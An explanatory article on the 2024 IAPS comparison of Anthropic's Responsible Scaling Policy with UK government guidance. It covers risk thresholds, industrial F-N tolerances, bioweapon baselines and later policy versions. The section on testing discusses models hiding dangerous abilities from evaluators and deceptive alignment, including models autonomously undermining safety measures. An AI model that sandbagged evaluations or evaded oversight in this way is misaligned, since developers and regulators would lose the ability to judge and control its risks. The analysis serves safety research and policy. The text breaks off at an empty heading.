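# The 2024 IAPS comparison of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy with UK government guidance

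## The two documents compared and how the comparison was made

A responsible scaling policy is a document in which an AI company sets out in advance which safeguards it will adopt as its models become more capable. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first one in September 2023. In October, the UK government published guidance on the same idea, which it called "responsible capability scaling". In *Responsible Scaling*, Anderson-Samways, Ee and colleagues (2024) compared the policy with the guidance. They judged the policy a commendable first step and counted among its strengths its plans for a pause and its making further development conditional on safeguards. They also judged that it fell short on several practices they considered vital: the risk thresholds were vague and probably too high, Anthropic had promised very little about alerting governments, and outside checks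 would start too late.

The report, dated 11 March 2024, lists five people on its title page: the research analysts Bill Anderson-Samways, Joe O'Brien and Marie Buhl, the policy and strategy manager Shaun Ee, and the acting co-director Zoe Williams. Their employer, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), is a think tank that operates legally and financially under Rethink Priorities, a Californian non-profit. IAPS takes no money from for-profit organisations, so Anthropic did not pay for the assessment. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker and one of IAPS's large funders, recommended $2,916,898 for salaries and running costs.

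### The UK guidance

Before the UK hosted an AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023, the Technology Secretary, Michelle Donelan, asked leading AI companies to publish their safety policies. Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI did so on 27 October. The same day, Donelan's department, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), issued *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023), a companion document to help readers understand the companies' policies. "Frontier AI" here means general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones of the day.

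The document covers nine processes. Responsible capability scaling comes first. Six more correspond to promises that many leading companies had already made in July 2023:

- testing models, including by attacking them as an adversary would ("red teaming")
- sharing information
- securing models against theft
- taking in reports of vulnerabilities
- labelling AI-generated material
- researching AI's risks

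The government then added two of its own, on preventing misuse and on controlling training data. IAPS dealt only with the first process, which has seven categories of practice:

1. Assess risks thoroughly before developing or deploying a model, and keep monitoring afterwards.
2. Fix "risk thresholds" in advance that limit how much risk the company will accept.
3. Commit in advance to specific mitigations at each threshold, then assess the residual risk, meaning whatever risk remains once they are in place.
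4. Adapt the mitigations to each stage of development and deployment.
5. Prepare to pause if a model reaches a threshold before the mitigations are ready.
6. Share details of risk assessments and mitigations with government authorities and other AI companies.
7. Set up strong internal accountability, alongside external verification.

Each category contains several specific suggestions. Under the seventh, for example, a company might have its board approve the scaling policy and name the individuals accountable for key decisions.

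The UK government described its guidance as "a potential menu" for a very small number of companies, and wrote that it "should not be read as government policy that must be enacted". It recommended no particular combination of practices, and warned that some might turn out to be infeasible or undesirable. In the accompanying press release, *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*, it wrote that safety "best practices have not yet been established for frontier AI development". Yet Anderson-Samways and colleagues called the guidance a list of best practices, and the most detailed guidance then available from an authoritative source. Theיsecond description is fair, but calling it a list of best practices gives it more authority than the government claimed. A company that omits a listed practice has not broken a standard, so where IAPS found a shortfall, its argument has to rest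 on the reasons for the practice and not on who suggested it. IAPS did give such reasons, at least briefly, for each practice it examined.

The government expected to update the guidance regularly but seems not to have done so. As of late 2026, its web page lists a single date, 27 October 2023, with a banner noting that it was published under the Sunak government and no notice of withdrawal or replacement. In July, Civil Service World's *Burnham merges DBT with DSIT and gives ‘digital’ back to DCMS* (2026) reported that the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, was merging the department behind the guidance with the business department. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a House of Commons report of 18 November, found that the UK still had no legislative framework for frontier AI safety. The first of the ten gaps it listed was the lack of any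 definition of acceptable harms and risk thresholds, which is roughly what the guidance's second category had invited companies to work out for themselves in 2023.

### Anthropic's policy, version 1.0

The policy IAPS assessed took effect on 19 September 2023. Anthropic (2023) limited it to catastrophic risks, meaning harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, directly caused by an AI model and impossible without it. The policy covers harm from people misusing a model, for instance to build biological weapons or mount cyberattacks, and harm from a model acting autonomously and replicating itself in ways its developers did not intend.

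Anthropic modelled its AI Safety Levels (ASLs) "loosely" on the US government's biosafety levels, which require laboratories to take stricter precautions with more dangerous pathogens. IAPS makes the minor error of calling these international standards. Each ASL pairs a degree of dangerous capability with two sets of safeguards. Containment measures address the danger of merely possessing a model, chiefly the theft of its weights, the numerical parameters needed to run it. Deployment measures address the danger of its use by customers or Anthropic's own staff. Each level keeps the safeguards of the levels below it and adds more.

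| Level | Capability | Containment measures | Deployment measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASL-1 | Obviously no risk of catastrophe, such as a 2018 language model or a chess program | None | None |
| ASL-2 (Anthropic's models in 2023) | Early signs of danger, such as bioweapon information that a search engine would not turn up but that is too unreliable to use | Security against opportunistic attackers; tests for warning signs of ASL-3 | Published model descriptions, rules on acceptable use, channels for reporting vulnerabilities, training to refuse harmful requests |
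| ASL-3 | A substantial increase in the risk of catastrophic misuse over tools such as search engines and textbooks, or low-level autonomy | Security that would probably stop non-state attackers and make theft expensive for states; need-to-know limits on training techniques; tests for warning signs of ASL-4 | Intensive expert red teaming, automated detection of misuse, controls on internal use, fast repair of weaknesses |
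| ASL-4 | An early guess only: AI as the main source of national security risk in a major area, self-replication in the real world, or a massive boost to a malicious AI programme | Not yet defined | Not yet defined |

Strictly, a label such as "ASL-3" refers to a set of safeguards, although Anthropic also used it as shorthand for a model that needs them. Whether a model needs them depends on its underlying ability, not on whether it refuses dangerous requests, because someone who stole the weights could cheaply train the refusals away.

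The analogy with biology is weaker at the highest levels, because the most dangerous pathogens already exist and biologists can study them, whereas nobody had built an ASL-4 model in 2023. Anthropic compared its position to "building the airplane while flying it" and made what it called iterative commitments. It defined ASL-2 and ASL-3 immediately and promised to define each later level before it first trained a model at the level below, so ASL-4 would be defined before it trained an ASL-3 model. It would pause training if its models' capabilities exceeded what its safeguards could handle. IAPS was therefore comparing the guidance with a policy that was partly unwritten. Anthropic sketched some ideas for ASL-4 but warned that they were likely to bear little resemblance to the final version. IAPS also called these ideas tentative, though some of its sharpest criticism was about them.

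Anthropic has since rewritten the policy several times. Version 3.4 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July. Its main parts are recommendations for the whole industry, a safety roadmap and periodic Risk Reports. Notes on the ASLs are now in an appendix.

### From a scorecard to a close reading

Before the IAPS comparison, the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge published a rapid review comparing the companies' policies with the guidance. The review, by Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lannquist and colleagues, appeared on 31 October 2023, four days after the government released the guidance. Fifteen researchers in AI safety, governance and forecasting scored all six companies on 42 practices drawn from the nine processes. A company earned 2 points for each practice its policy clearly met, 1 for each it perhaps met and 0 for each it failed to meet, for a maximum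 of 84. At least two people assigned or checked every score.

Anthropic scored highest, with 82%. Google DeepMind and Microsoft each scored 75%, OpenAI 74%, Amazon 58% and Meta 48%. These are percentages of points, not of practices met. Anthropic's 82% is about 69 points, which a company could get by clearly meeting anywhere from 27 to 34 of the 42 practices, with "maybe" marks providing the remaining points.

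The result that mattered most to IAPS was Anthropic's strong showing on responsible capability scaling. Anthropic was the only one of the six companies that had published a policy on the subject. Google DeepMind was still preparing its own, OpenAI had announced one but not released it, and Microsoft pointed to OpenAI's. Anthropic therefore did well largely because it had a policy, and readers learned little from the review about how good that policy was. Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues themselves asked for more detailed analyses.

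The headline score also says little about quality because the two documents had overlapping influences. Anthropic's policy came out 38 days before the guidance, and the government acknowledged that the guidance collected practices some companies already followed. The guidance's section on capability scaling probably drew on Anthropic's policy, the only one of its kind then published. Anthropic wrote its policy with UK, EU and US policy proposals in view, and with advice from ARC Evals, the testing group now called METR, which was developing the general idea of such policies. Agreement between the two documents in broad outline is therefore weak evidence of quality, and the detail is a better test.

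Anderson-Samways and colleagues narrowed the comparison to one of the nine processes and one of the six companies, and examined concrete suggestions rather than headline practices. For example, they contrasted the general advice to prepare for a pause in development or deployment with the more specific advice to prepare to pause training runs or reduce access to models already in use. They chose Anthropic because its policy was the first of its kind and its commitments were concrete enough to yield lessons for others. OpenAI had by then published a comparable document, its Preparedness Framework, which they mentioned but left out of the comparison.

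### How IAPS chose seven practices

IAPS counted 27 sub-recommendations in the guidance on responsible capability scaling. The government did not number them, so the total depends a little on how one divides the paragraphs. The researchers shortened the list in four steps.

1. Each researcher, working alone, picked six sub-recommendations that seemed essential. The test was whether any scaling policy that lacked the practice would fail to reduce catastrophic risk significantly.
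2. The group compared its choices and discussed the substantive disagreements.
3. It kept every sub-recommendation that at least half of the researchers thought essential, which left eight.
4. It merged two of the eight, both about risk thresholds, and so arrived at seven practices to analyse.

| Practice | Category in the guidance | IAPS's reason for calling it essential |
|---|---|---|
| Rigorous risk assessment | 1 | Without it nobody can tell which level a model belongs to, or whether safeguards have lowered the risk enough |
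| Monitoring during development and after deployment | 1 | A model may leak before release, and new tools or further training can create new risks after it |
| Describing, operationalising and refining risk thresholds | 2 | A company cannot plan its responses without thresholds, or apply them without a clear boundary |
| Proceeding only if specific mitigations are in place | 3 | Thresholds add no safety unless actions follow from them |
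| Informing government authorities when a model meets a threshold | 3 | Some risks, such as catastrophic misuse, need a government response |
| Preparing to pause training or reduce access | 5 | The stakes are too high for a company to carry on without the mitigations |
| Verification by outsiders | 7 | Nobody can otherwise tell reliably whether a model has crossed a threshold and the company has acted |

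The procedure is clear enough to understand but is not described in enough detail to repeat. The researchers refer to "the four IAPS researchers who authored this paper", but the title page names five people, and they do not explain who did not take part. With four people, "at least half" means two, so a practice could be kept even if two of them had not picked it. They published neither a tally of the votes nor a full list of the 27. The test in the first step, whether a policy would fail without a given practice, also fits badly with a fixed allowance of six picks, because more than six practices could pass it. No researcher could have picked all eight that the group kept. "High priorities" would be a safer description of the eight than "essential".

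Nothing from the fourth or sixth category survived. That removed the advice to release models in small or reversible ways before large or irreversible ones, to plan for uses the developer did not intend, and to publish summaries of risk assessments. From the other categories IAPS left out, among other things:

- reassessing residual risk once mitigations are in place
- setting cautious "buffer" thresholds, so that a model does not overshoot the dangerous one
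- consulting outsiders when setting thresholds
- weighing the particular risks of open-source release
- internal accountability, including board sign-off and the separation of roles in risk management

Version 1.0 included relevant commitments on several of these points. Anthropic required its board to approve any change to the policy, appointed a Responsible Scaling Officer to report to the board every quarter, and promised a channel for anonymous reports of non-compliance. It set its tests to trigger below the level of real concern, to provide a buffer. Its red teaming for ASL-3 had to be done with the safeguards switched on, which amounts to a check on the residual risk of misuse. Anthropic would probably have done somewhat better in a review of all 27 sub-recommendations than in the review of eight, though a full review might also have found new faults.

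### What a comparison of this kind can establish

For each practice, the IAPS researchers described what Anthropic had committed to, assessed it and recommended changes, but gave no scores. Readers can check these judgements against the policy's text more easily than they could check a mark out of two, but cannot add them up or compare them with the Leverhulme Centre's 82%. Anderson-Samways and colleagues also drew on other literature and their own interpretation of the government's guidance. Their best-known proposal, to borrow numerical risk limits from other industries, goes well beyond anything DSIT had written. Anthropic could therefore fail to meet an IAPS recommendation and still follow the guidance.

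A third review of the same material shows how much the result depends on the assessor. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies catastrophic risk from AI, published *Thoughts on the AI Safety Summit company policy requests and responses* (2023) on the same day as the Leverhulme Centre's review. The reviewer found most of the government's requests reasonable, thought independent risk assessments were glaringly absent, and rated none of the companies' policies close to adequate. The two reviews differ less over what the policies contain than over the standard to apply, since the Leverhulme Centre asked whether a company had done what the government listed and MIRI asked whether the policy was adequate to the danger. IAPS falls somewhere between the two. It took its headings from the guidance but relied on its own view of what would reduce catastrophic risk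 when assessing the policy under each one.

The recommendations for "other AI companies" need to be read carefully, because IAPS examined no other company's policy. It could identify which of Anthropic's practices were worth copying, but not which companies already followed them. Few other companies had published such policies by March 2024. At a summit in Seoul two months later, sixteen companies agreed to publish them, and twelve had done so by December 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

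IAPS selected its practices for their relevance to catastrophic risk, so the comparison could not test whether the scope of Anthropic's policy is too narrow. The guidance calls for risk assessments that attempt to cover "all plausible and consequential risks", and its example of a threshold is a significant increase in cyberattacks or fraud. Anthropic's policy deliberately excludes ordinary fraud, and that narrow scope would count as a gap under the guidance as written. IAPS took the reasonable position that the scope was right for a scaling policy, because harms such as bias and discrimination already appear in smaller models and do not come purely from scaling.

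## Risk thresholds and the proposal to borrow tolerances from other industries

The UK guidance recommends thresholds specific enough that observers with the same information would agree on whether a model had crossed one. Anderson-Samways and colleagues thought Anthropic's misuse thresholds were not specific enough. A model reached ASL-3 if access to it would "substantially increase" the risk of catastrophic misuse. Anthropic's early guess was that a model would reach ASL-4 if it made AI the "primary source" of danger in a field such as biological weapons.

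The complaint does not apply to every threshold in version 1.0. For autonomy, Anthropic set the ASL-3 threshold at a 50% success rate on a published list of tasks, which anyone with access to the model could check. But nobody knows what yearly chance of disaster a 50% score implies, as IAPS pointed out in a footnote about similar tests of Claude 3. IAPS wanted thresholds that outsiders could verify and that also measured harm to society. These two aims conflict, which causes most of the difficulties with its proposal.

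### Societal risk and F-N curves

IAPS proposed adopting risk limits from industries that already have to manage catastrophic risks. Safety regulators often limit "societal risk", the risk of a single accident that kills many people, more tightly than the risk of isolated deaths. One reason is that an accident with many deaths usually indicates a serious safety failure.

Regulators draw these limits on a graph called an F-N curve. The horizontal axis shows a number of deaths, N, and the vertical axis shows F, the expected yearly frequency of accidents that kill N or more people. Both scales are logarithmic, so a typical limit, F = C/Nᵃ, is a straight line. C sets the overall strictness, and the exponent a sets how quickly the limit tightens as deaths increase. An operator estimates the curve for its own site and compares it with the line. Any part above the line is intolerable except in extraordinary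 circumstances. Risk below a second line, usually 100 times lower, is "broadly acceptable" and needs no further reduction. Between the two lines, the operator should keep reducing the risk until the cost of doing more is grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

IAPS took its figures from a survey by Flamberg and colleagues (2016). *General Knowledge* (Rose, Flamberg and colleagues, 2016), a set of slides on what is almost certainly the same study, was presented to a working group of the US pipeline regulator and describes limits from several countries. The UK's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), for example, considers an accident killing 50 or more people at a single site intolerable if it is expected more than once in 5,000 years. The HSE's line has a = 1, so the tolerated frequency falls in proportion to the number of deaths, and the limit for 1,000 deaths is once in 100,000 years. The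 Dutch line has a = 2, so ten times as many deaths lower the tolerated frequency a hundredfold.

IAPS found that maximum tolerances for events killing at least 1,000 people ranged from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 10 billion a year. The UK's Health and Safety Executive set the most lenient in 1991, and the International Maritime Organization still uses it for some purposes. The strictest applies to hazardous facilities in the Czech Republic, and IAPS conceded that it may be unrealistic for many of them. IAPS tentatively suggested that a company choose its ASL-4 threshold from this range and set its ASL-3 threshold 100 times lower.

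| Threshold | Laxest option | Strictest option |
|---|---|---|
| ASL-4 (maximum tolerable) | 1 in 10,000 a year | 1 in 10 billion a year |
| ASL-3 (broadly acceptable) | 1 in 1 million a year | 1 in 1 trillion a year |

IAPS wanted proportionally lower tolerances for disasters that kill 10,000, 100,000 and 1 million people. Under the laxest option for ASL-4, the limit for a million deaths would be 1 in 10 million a year, or 1 in 10 billion with the steeper Dutch slope.

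Because other industries offer a method for setting limits but no single number, two companies could follow the IAPS proposal and choose limits that differ by a factor of a million. IAPS wanted a government body or an industry group such as the Frontier Model Forum to develop a common standard eventually. It also worried that one company's strict limits would achieve little in a race if its competitors did not share them.

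### The bioweapons example

IAPS converted Anthropic's ASL-4 threshold into a yearly probability to argue that it was probably too high. If AI is the primary source of biological risk, it must pose at least as much risk as everything else. For the non-AI baseline, IAPS used Millett and Snyder-Beattie's *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* (2017), which put the chance of a bioweapons disaster killing thousands to tens of thousands of people at 1% a year, though IAPS wrote "above 1%". An AI risk of 1% a year would be 100 times the laxest industrial tolerance.

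The 1% is a rough figure. Millett and Snyder-Beattie counted 18 cases between 1915 and 2000 in which states used biological weapons or may have done so, or about a 20% chance each year. They halved this because many of the cases occurred during rare wars between great powers. They then put the annual chance of a smaller attack at 10% and of a disaster at 1%. They based the size of a disaster on two outbreaks. One killed an estimated 30,000 people after Japanese attacks in China. The other, an anthrax epidemic with more than 17,000 cases, may have been natural. They described the true rate as highly uncertain and meant their models for order-of-magnitude comparisons.

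Other baselines are easy to find, even in the same paper. Millett and Snyder-Beattie also modelled terrorism with a power law, in which the chance that an attack kills at least N people is inversely proportional to the square root of N. At one attack a year, that implies about a 3% yearly chance of an attack killing 1,000 or more. Millett and Snyder-Beattie judged that non-state attackers, whom Anthropic expected ASL-3 models to help first, had so far lacked the capability to cause a catastrophe, which suggests a much lower baseline for this group.

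The hundredfold gap also depends on how one reads "primary source". Anthropic explained the phrase with a hypothetical in which security professionals discussing cybersecurity would mainly mean AI-assisted attacks. This describes AI's share of attacks, some of which would have happened anyway, whereas IAPS was measuring the disasters that AI adds. Anthropic also offered other possible criteria for ASL-4, any one of which might suffice. One that IAPS did not mention was that using the model without safeguards could cause millions of deaths. IAPS therefore showed that one reading of one provisional criterion was lax by industrial standards.

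### Baselines that move

IAPS also objected that the ASL-4 threshold is relative, meaning that it measures the risk from AI as a proportion of the non-AI baseline. An absolute threshold would limit the risk that AI adds to a fixed amount, such as 0.01 percentage points a year, even if the baseline changed.

| Non-AI risk of a biological catastrophe | AI risk that triggers a relative threshold | AI risk that triggers an absolute threshold |
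|---|---|---|
| 0.1% a year | 0.1% a year | 0.01% a year |
| 1% a year | 1% a year | 0.01% a year |
| 10% a year | 10% a year | 0.01% a year |

If biotechnology raised the baseline risk to 10%, AI could add almost another 10% before ASL-4 applied. If better biosecurity cut the baseline, a model could reach ASL-4 without becoming any more dangerous. A less scrupulous company could also pick whichever study gave the highest baseline. A relative threshold therefore seems to measure the wrong thing, and IAPS was right to prefer an absolute one. Its version still needs a baseline, because working out how much risk AI adds means estimating what would have happened without it.

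Anthropic had partly anticipated the objection. It explained in a footnote to version 1.0 that it defined the ASLs by "risk relative to baseline", and that a model might drop from ASL-3 to ASL-2 if defences improved or dangerous information became easier to find. The example of improved defences fits an absolute threshold better than a proportional one, because better defences reduce both the harm a model can add and the baseline, so the ratio between the two might not change. Anthropic may well have meant by "relative" roughly what IAPS meant by "absolute", which was the risk on top of the baseline. IAPS found it unclear which kind of threshold Anthropic was using outside ASL-4.

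The footnote also excluded other companies' language models from the baseline, to avoid a "race to the bottom". Without that rule, each company could argue that its own dangerous models made little difference because its competitors' models were dangerous too.

### Whether industrial limits fit AI

The main problem with the IAPS proposal is that industrial limits usually apply to the risk that remains with safety measures working. The HSE based its 1991 limit of 1 in 10,000 a year on a study of Canvey Island, a complex of chemical and petrochemical sites. According to Rose and colleagues, public and government scrutiny had found the risks there "just tolerable" with risk reduction measures included. IAPS applied the same figure to an AI model before any mitigation, whereas the UK guidance takes existing mitigations into account.

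This makes the proposal much stricter than the practice it draws on. Suppose a model has an unmitigated risk of just under 1% a year, just short of ASL-4 as IAPS read it. It would still need ASL-3 safeguards. If these prevented 99% of the risk, the public would face a risk of just under 1 in 10,000 a year, which is within the loosest industrial limit. The 99% is illustrative, and real safeguards may prevent much less. But IAPS could not show from the unmitigated figure alone that Anthropic would accept more risk than other industries do.

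Companies have good reason to assess a model before mitigation when deciding which safeguards it needs, since someone who stole the model could remove some of them. That does not explain why the trigger should equal a limit that regulators designed for residual risk, which is the risk left after mitigation. IAPS wanted companies to continue mitigating until the risk fell below a target set in advance. An industrial tolerance would fit more naturally as that target, but IAPS gave no figure for it.

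It is also unclear how much activity a single limit should cover. Rose and colleagues warned that a limit has to match the scale of the assessment. The HSE has one limit for a single site and another, ten times laxer, for several sites together. IAPS wrote that the HSE had later tightened its 1991 limit tenfold, but the slides suggest that the 1991 limit still applies to several sites together and that the stricter limit applies to single sites.

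IAPS applied its limit to each model. If twelve companies each had one model with an annual risk just under 1 in 10,000, the combined annual risk could approach 12 in 10,000, though it would be lower if the same attackers would have used any of the models. But a single limit of 1 in 10,000 for all AI would be very strict by industrial standards. A thousand chemical sites that each just met the HSE's single-site limit would together produce an accident killing 1,000 people about once a century.

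IAPS also recommended that companies set separate thresholds for more specific risks, such as biological misuse and cyber misuse. The reason is sound: a "significant" increase means something different in each field and calls for different safeguards. Anthropic had already promised to define threats and tests for both, and IAPS suggested that companies publish deadlines for covering further fields. But if ten kinds of risk each receive the full allowance, the total allowance is ten times as large, and IAPS did not discuss whether the different kinds of risk should share a single allowance.

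Such small probabilities are also hard to estimate. With a baseline of 1% a year, the laxest ASL-4 option amounts to a 1% increase in the existing risk, and the laxest ASL-3 option to a 0.01% increase. Both are far smaller than the uncertainty about the baseline. Engineers can estimate the chance of a rare accident by combining failure rates for pipes and valves, but there is no comparable record of how often people with AI assistance succeed in making weapons. Even among pipeline operators, only nine of the 24 that answered a survey by Rose and colleagues had defined an intolerable level of risk, and operators cited a lack of historical data among the obstacles.

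IAPS acknowledged that very low probabilities are hard to measure and recommended qualitative thresholds as well as numerical ones. This weakens its original argument that Anthropic's wording could not be verified. Experts who disagree about whether a risk has increased "substantially" may also disagree about whether it is 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 100,000. A numerical limit is more precise, but it does not help them tell whether a model has crossed it.

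F-N lines can also give inconsistent results, a weakness that Evans and Verlander (1997) criticised in *What Is Wrong with Criterion FN-Lines for Judging the Tolerability of Risk?* Under the HSE's 1991 line, F = 0.1/N, an activity fails if its only possible accident would kill 1,000 people and has a 1.1 in 10,000 chance of happening each year. That activity causes an average of 0.11 deaths a year, while one whose curve follows the line exactly from 1 death to 1,000 passes despite causing an average of about 0.75. A regulator that cares about total deaths would prefer the activity that fails.

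Numerical limits still have advantages. They force people to state their assumptions, and let them add up risks from different sources and ask why society should tolerate more danger from AI than from a refinery. *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) proposed a compromise in which companies would use risk thresholds to help choose capability thresholds, then rely mainly on the capability thresholds when making decisions. IAPS had similarly asked companies to link their capability tests to societal risk tolerances. This seems the most useful role for numerical limits, because an estimate too uncertain to trigger a pause may still show that a capability threshold is far too high.

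### Thresholds in version 3.4

Anthropic has not adopted the proposal for yearly probabilities. Version 3.4 of its policy pairs capability thresholds with recommendations for the whole industry, most of which call for a developer to make a "strong argument" that its models are safe. For example, if a model could significantly help people with basic technical training to make known kinds of chemical or biological weapons, the developer should argue strongly that individuals and small teams will not become "significantly more likely" to cause catastrophic harm. This argument takes the developer's safeguards into account, which is closer to industrial practice than the IAPS proposal was. The term "significantly" is still as open to interpretation as it was in 2023.

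Some of the thresholds have become more specific. The one for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons covers a model that could replace a world-leading specialist, of whom there are perhaps hundreds, for a team with millions of dollars. The weapons must be able to cause harm at least comparable to COVID-19. Anthropic suggests using a world with only the best AI models of 2023 as the baseline, which keeps the AI part of it fixed. Anthropic has thus divided biological misuse more finely, as IAPS wanted, but the policy's table of thresholds has no row for cyber misuse.

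Anthropic's 2023 definition of catastrophic risk started at thousands of deaths, but the term now refers to the most severe potential harms, "such as existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems". This change would move the policy to the far right of an F-N curve, where tolerable frequencies are lowest and hardest to estimate.

In version 3.4, Anthropic uses "absolute risk" differently from IAPS, to mean the risk that remains after mitigation. It contrasts this with "marginal risk", which takes into account the risks that other AI systems pose anyway. Anthropic can now rely partly on marginal risk to justify going ahead when the absolute risk across the industry is high. This is a retreat from the 2023 footnote, which ruled out using competitors' models as an excuse. Anthropic must publish its comparison with competitors, and if the argument plays a major role, the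 board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the Risk Report. Anthropic justifies the change by arguing that a careful company that pauses alone may leave the least careful ones to set the pace.

In its Risk Report of August 2026, Anthropic expressed its overall ratings in words. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reported that Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misaligned AI in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on a personal website, notes that the rating for automated research stayed at "low", but with less conviction. According to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Anthropic set out a formal model for misalignment but treated the other threats less formally. Readers cannot tell whether "low"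 means 1 in 100 or 1 in 10,000, so they cannot compare it with any industrial tolerance.

### The AI research threshold

One threshold in version 3.4, for AI that automates AI research, does contain a number. One way to meet it is for Anthropic to "observe or expect" AI capabilities to progress at double the fastest rate sustained over at least three generations of models before AI contributed much to the research. It must also be plausible that automation accounts for a substantial part of the increase and that the trend will lead to further acceleration. Under Anthropic's definition of "double", if models normally improved by the equivalent of a ninefold increase in computing power each year, they would now have to improve by the equivalent of an 81-fold increase. The company revised this threshold in both April and July 2026 and admitted that it had "proven difficult to operationalize".

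In November 2026 several people tried to apply the threshold. METR, which had access to extensive non-public data, examined whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. AP (2026) reported its finding that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) gave the uncertainty range as about 1.3 to 3 times the earlier rate, so the evidence did not settle whether the threshold had been crossed. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that its July models posed a low catastrophic risk, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. A day later, Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) concluded from METR's public findings that Anthropic appeared to have crossed it. Cotra works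 at METR but had not taken part in the assessment or seen the unredacted version.

Anthropic's position changed within days. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, quotes three of its documents. In an amended prospectus, Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, it judged that the model had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". On 10 November it announced in a further securities filing that it had met the threshold. It based this judgement on its general pace and the models it expected to build, not on the performance of existing ones. Zinner points out that the last two statements are compatible, because one is about a single model and the other is about the direction of the company's research.

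By the UK guidance's standard, the threshold did only moderately well. The number narrowed the dispute, and outsiders could argue that Anthropic had crossed the line before the company announced it, which nobody could have done with a rating of "low". But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) notes that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR's researchers saw that evidence and thought much of it was open to several interpretations, and both they and Anthropic's researchers remained significantly uncertain. If specialists with this much access cannot say confidently whether progress has doubled, they would find it much harder to agree that the yearly risk of a catastrophe had passed 1 in 10,000.

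## Testing models and monitoring them after release

Even a well-worded threshold is useful only if a company can tell whether a model has reached it. In version 1.0 of its policy, Anthropic planned to forecast a new model's capabilities before each training run, including how likely it was to reach the next ASL, and to test the model for dangerous capabilities during and after training. Anderson-Samways and colleagues praised this combination as a "one-two punch" and recommended it to other companies.

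Forecasting and testing each cover a weakness in the other. Safeguards take time to build, and Anthropic expected ASL-4 security to need several years of planning, so a company that waits for a test to reveal a danger may have nothing ready. A forecast can give enough notice, but AI capabilities are hard to forecast. A test requires no prediction, and if it shows that a model already has a dangerous ability, the company knows it has to act immediately.

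The praise was a little generous about the forecasts, which Anthropic described as internal estimates to inform executives and the board, and "not hard commitments". Only a test result could trigger the next set of safeguards, however alarming a forecast was, so the policy depended mainly on the quality of the tests.

### Why tests can understate danger

IAPS gave two reasons why a model may be more dangerous than its test results suggest. The first is that a model may be able to do much more than it did under the conditions of a particular test. IAPS cited a 2023 finding by Bsharat and colleagues that a model gave better answers when the user offered it a $300,000 tip. It also cited 2022 work on chain-of-thought prompting, which gets a model to reason step by step before answering. These techniques are now dated, but testers who have not found the best way to use a model will still score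 it too low, and they cannot tell by how much.

Anthropic had conceded that nobody could "truly upper-bound the capabilities of generative models", but it had taken precautions against scores that were too low. It defined an ASL-3 model partly by what the model could do after further improvements costing less than 1% of its training budget. In the tests for autonomy, Anthropic would train the model not to refuse, count a task as passed if the model succeeded once in ten attempts, and have a person read the records to check that a poor set-up had not caused the failures. These precautions help with techniques the testers already know about, but not with those discovered later.

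A model might also hide an ability. AI systems already face incentives in training to make human assessors think they can do things they cannot, and IAPS warned that future systems might face incentives to hide what they can do. It discussed this under the heading of "deceptive alignment", meaning that a model appears to share its developers' aims when it does not. Hiding abilities overlaps with deceptive alignment but is distinct from it, since a model could have bad aims without hiding what it can do. Anthropic had also raised the possibility of hidden abilities, but only for ASL-4 models.

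In a footnote, IAPS suggested combining the probability of deception with the test result. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a model has a dangerous ability. Suppose also that a test detects the ability 90% of the time if the model is not hiding it, never detects it if the model is hiding it, and gives no false alarms. If the testers can rule out hiding, a clean result lowers the probability that the model has the ability to about 2.4%. If there is a 30% chance that a model with the ability would hide it, the same result lowers the probability only to about 8.5%.

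These numbers are invented, and nobody had a reliable way to estimate the 30%. IAPS also described the two assessments as independent, which is doubtful because more capable models are probably better at deceiving their testers.

### The affirmative case

If clean test results are weak evidence of safety, a company with very capable models needs stronger evidence. In its sketch of ASL-4, Anthropic proposed making an "affirmative case" that its models would not autonomously try to undermine its safety measures or cause a large-scale catastrophe. Anthropic would then need positive evidence of safety, beyond tests that found no sign of danger.

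Anderson-Samways and colleagues wanted other companies to copy this principle, but thought that "producing such a foolproof case may be close to impossible" with existing methods. They asked companies and governments to fund three kinds of work:

- mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out from a model's internal computations how it produces its answers
- tests for deceptive alignment, such as those that the research organisation Apollo Research was developing
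- other methods that make testers less likely to underestimate a model

Anthropic had already written that affirmative evidence of safety was "generally not possible today". The word "foolproof" was IAPS's. A requirement that a company cannot meet is not necessarily bad, because the policy would then have required a pause. The greater danger is that the company will relax the requirement as its models approach the threshold.

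Later versions of the policy set a more achievable standard. In version 2.0, which took effect in October 2024, Anthropic expected to need a strong affirmative case about misaligned goals once a model could automate AI research. By February 2026, Anthropic described this as identifying the most immediate misalignment risks and explaining how it had mitigated them, which a company can do without showing that its models will never attempt sabotage.

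Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) wrote a practice version for the models Anthropic had deployed by summer 2025. They concluded that the risk of misaligned actions contributing substantially to a later catastrophe was "very low, but not fully negligible". This supports IAPS's doubts about a foolproof case but also shows that a company can make a useful safety argument without one.

### The testing schedule and Anthropic's own review

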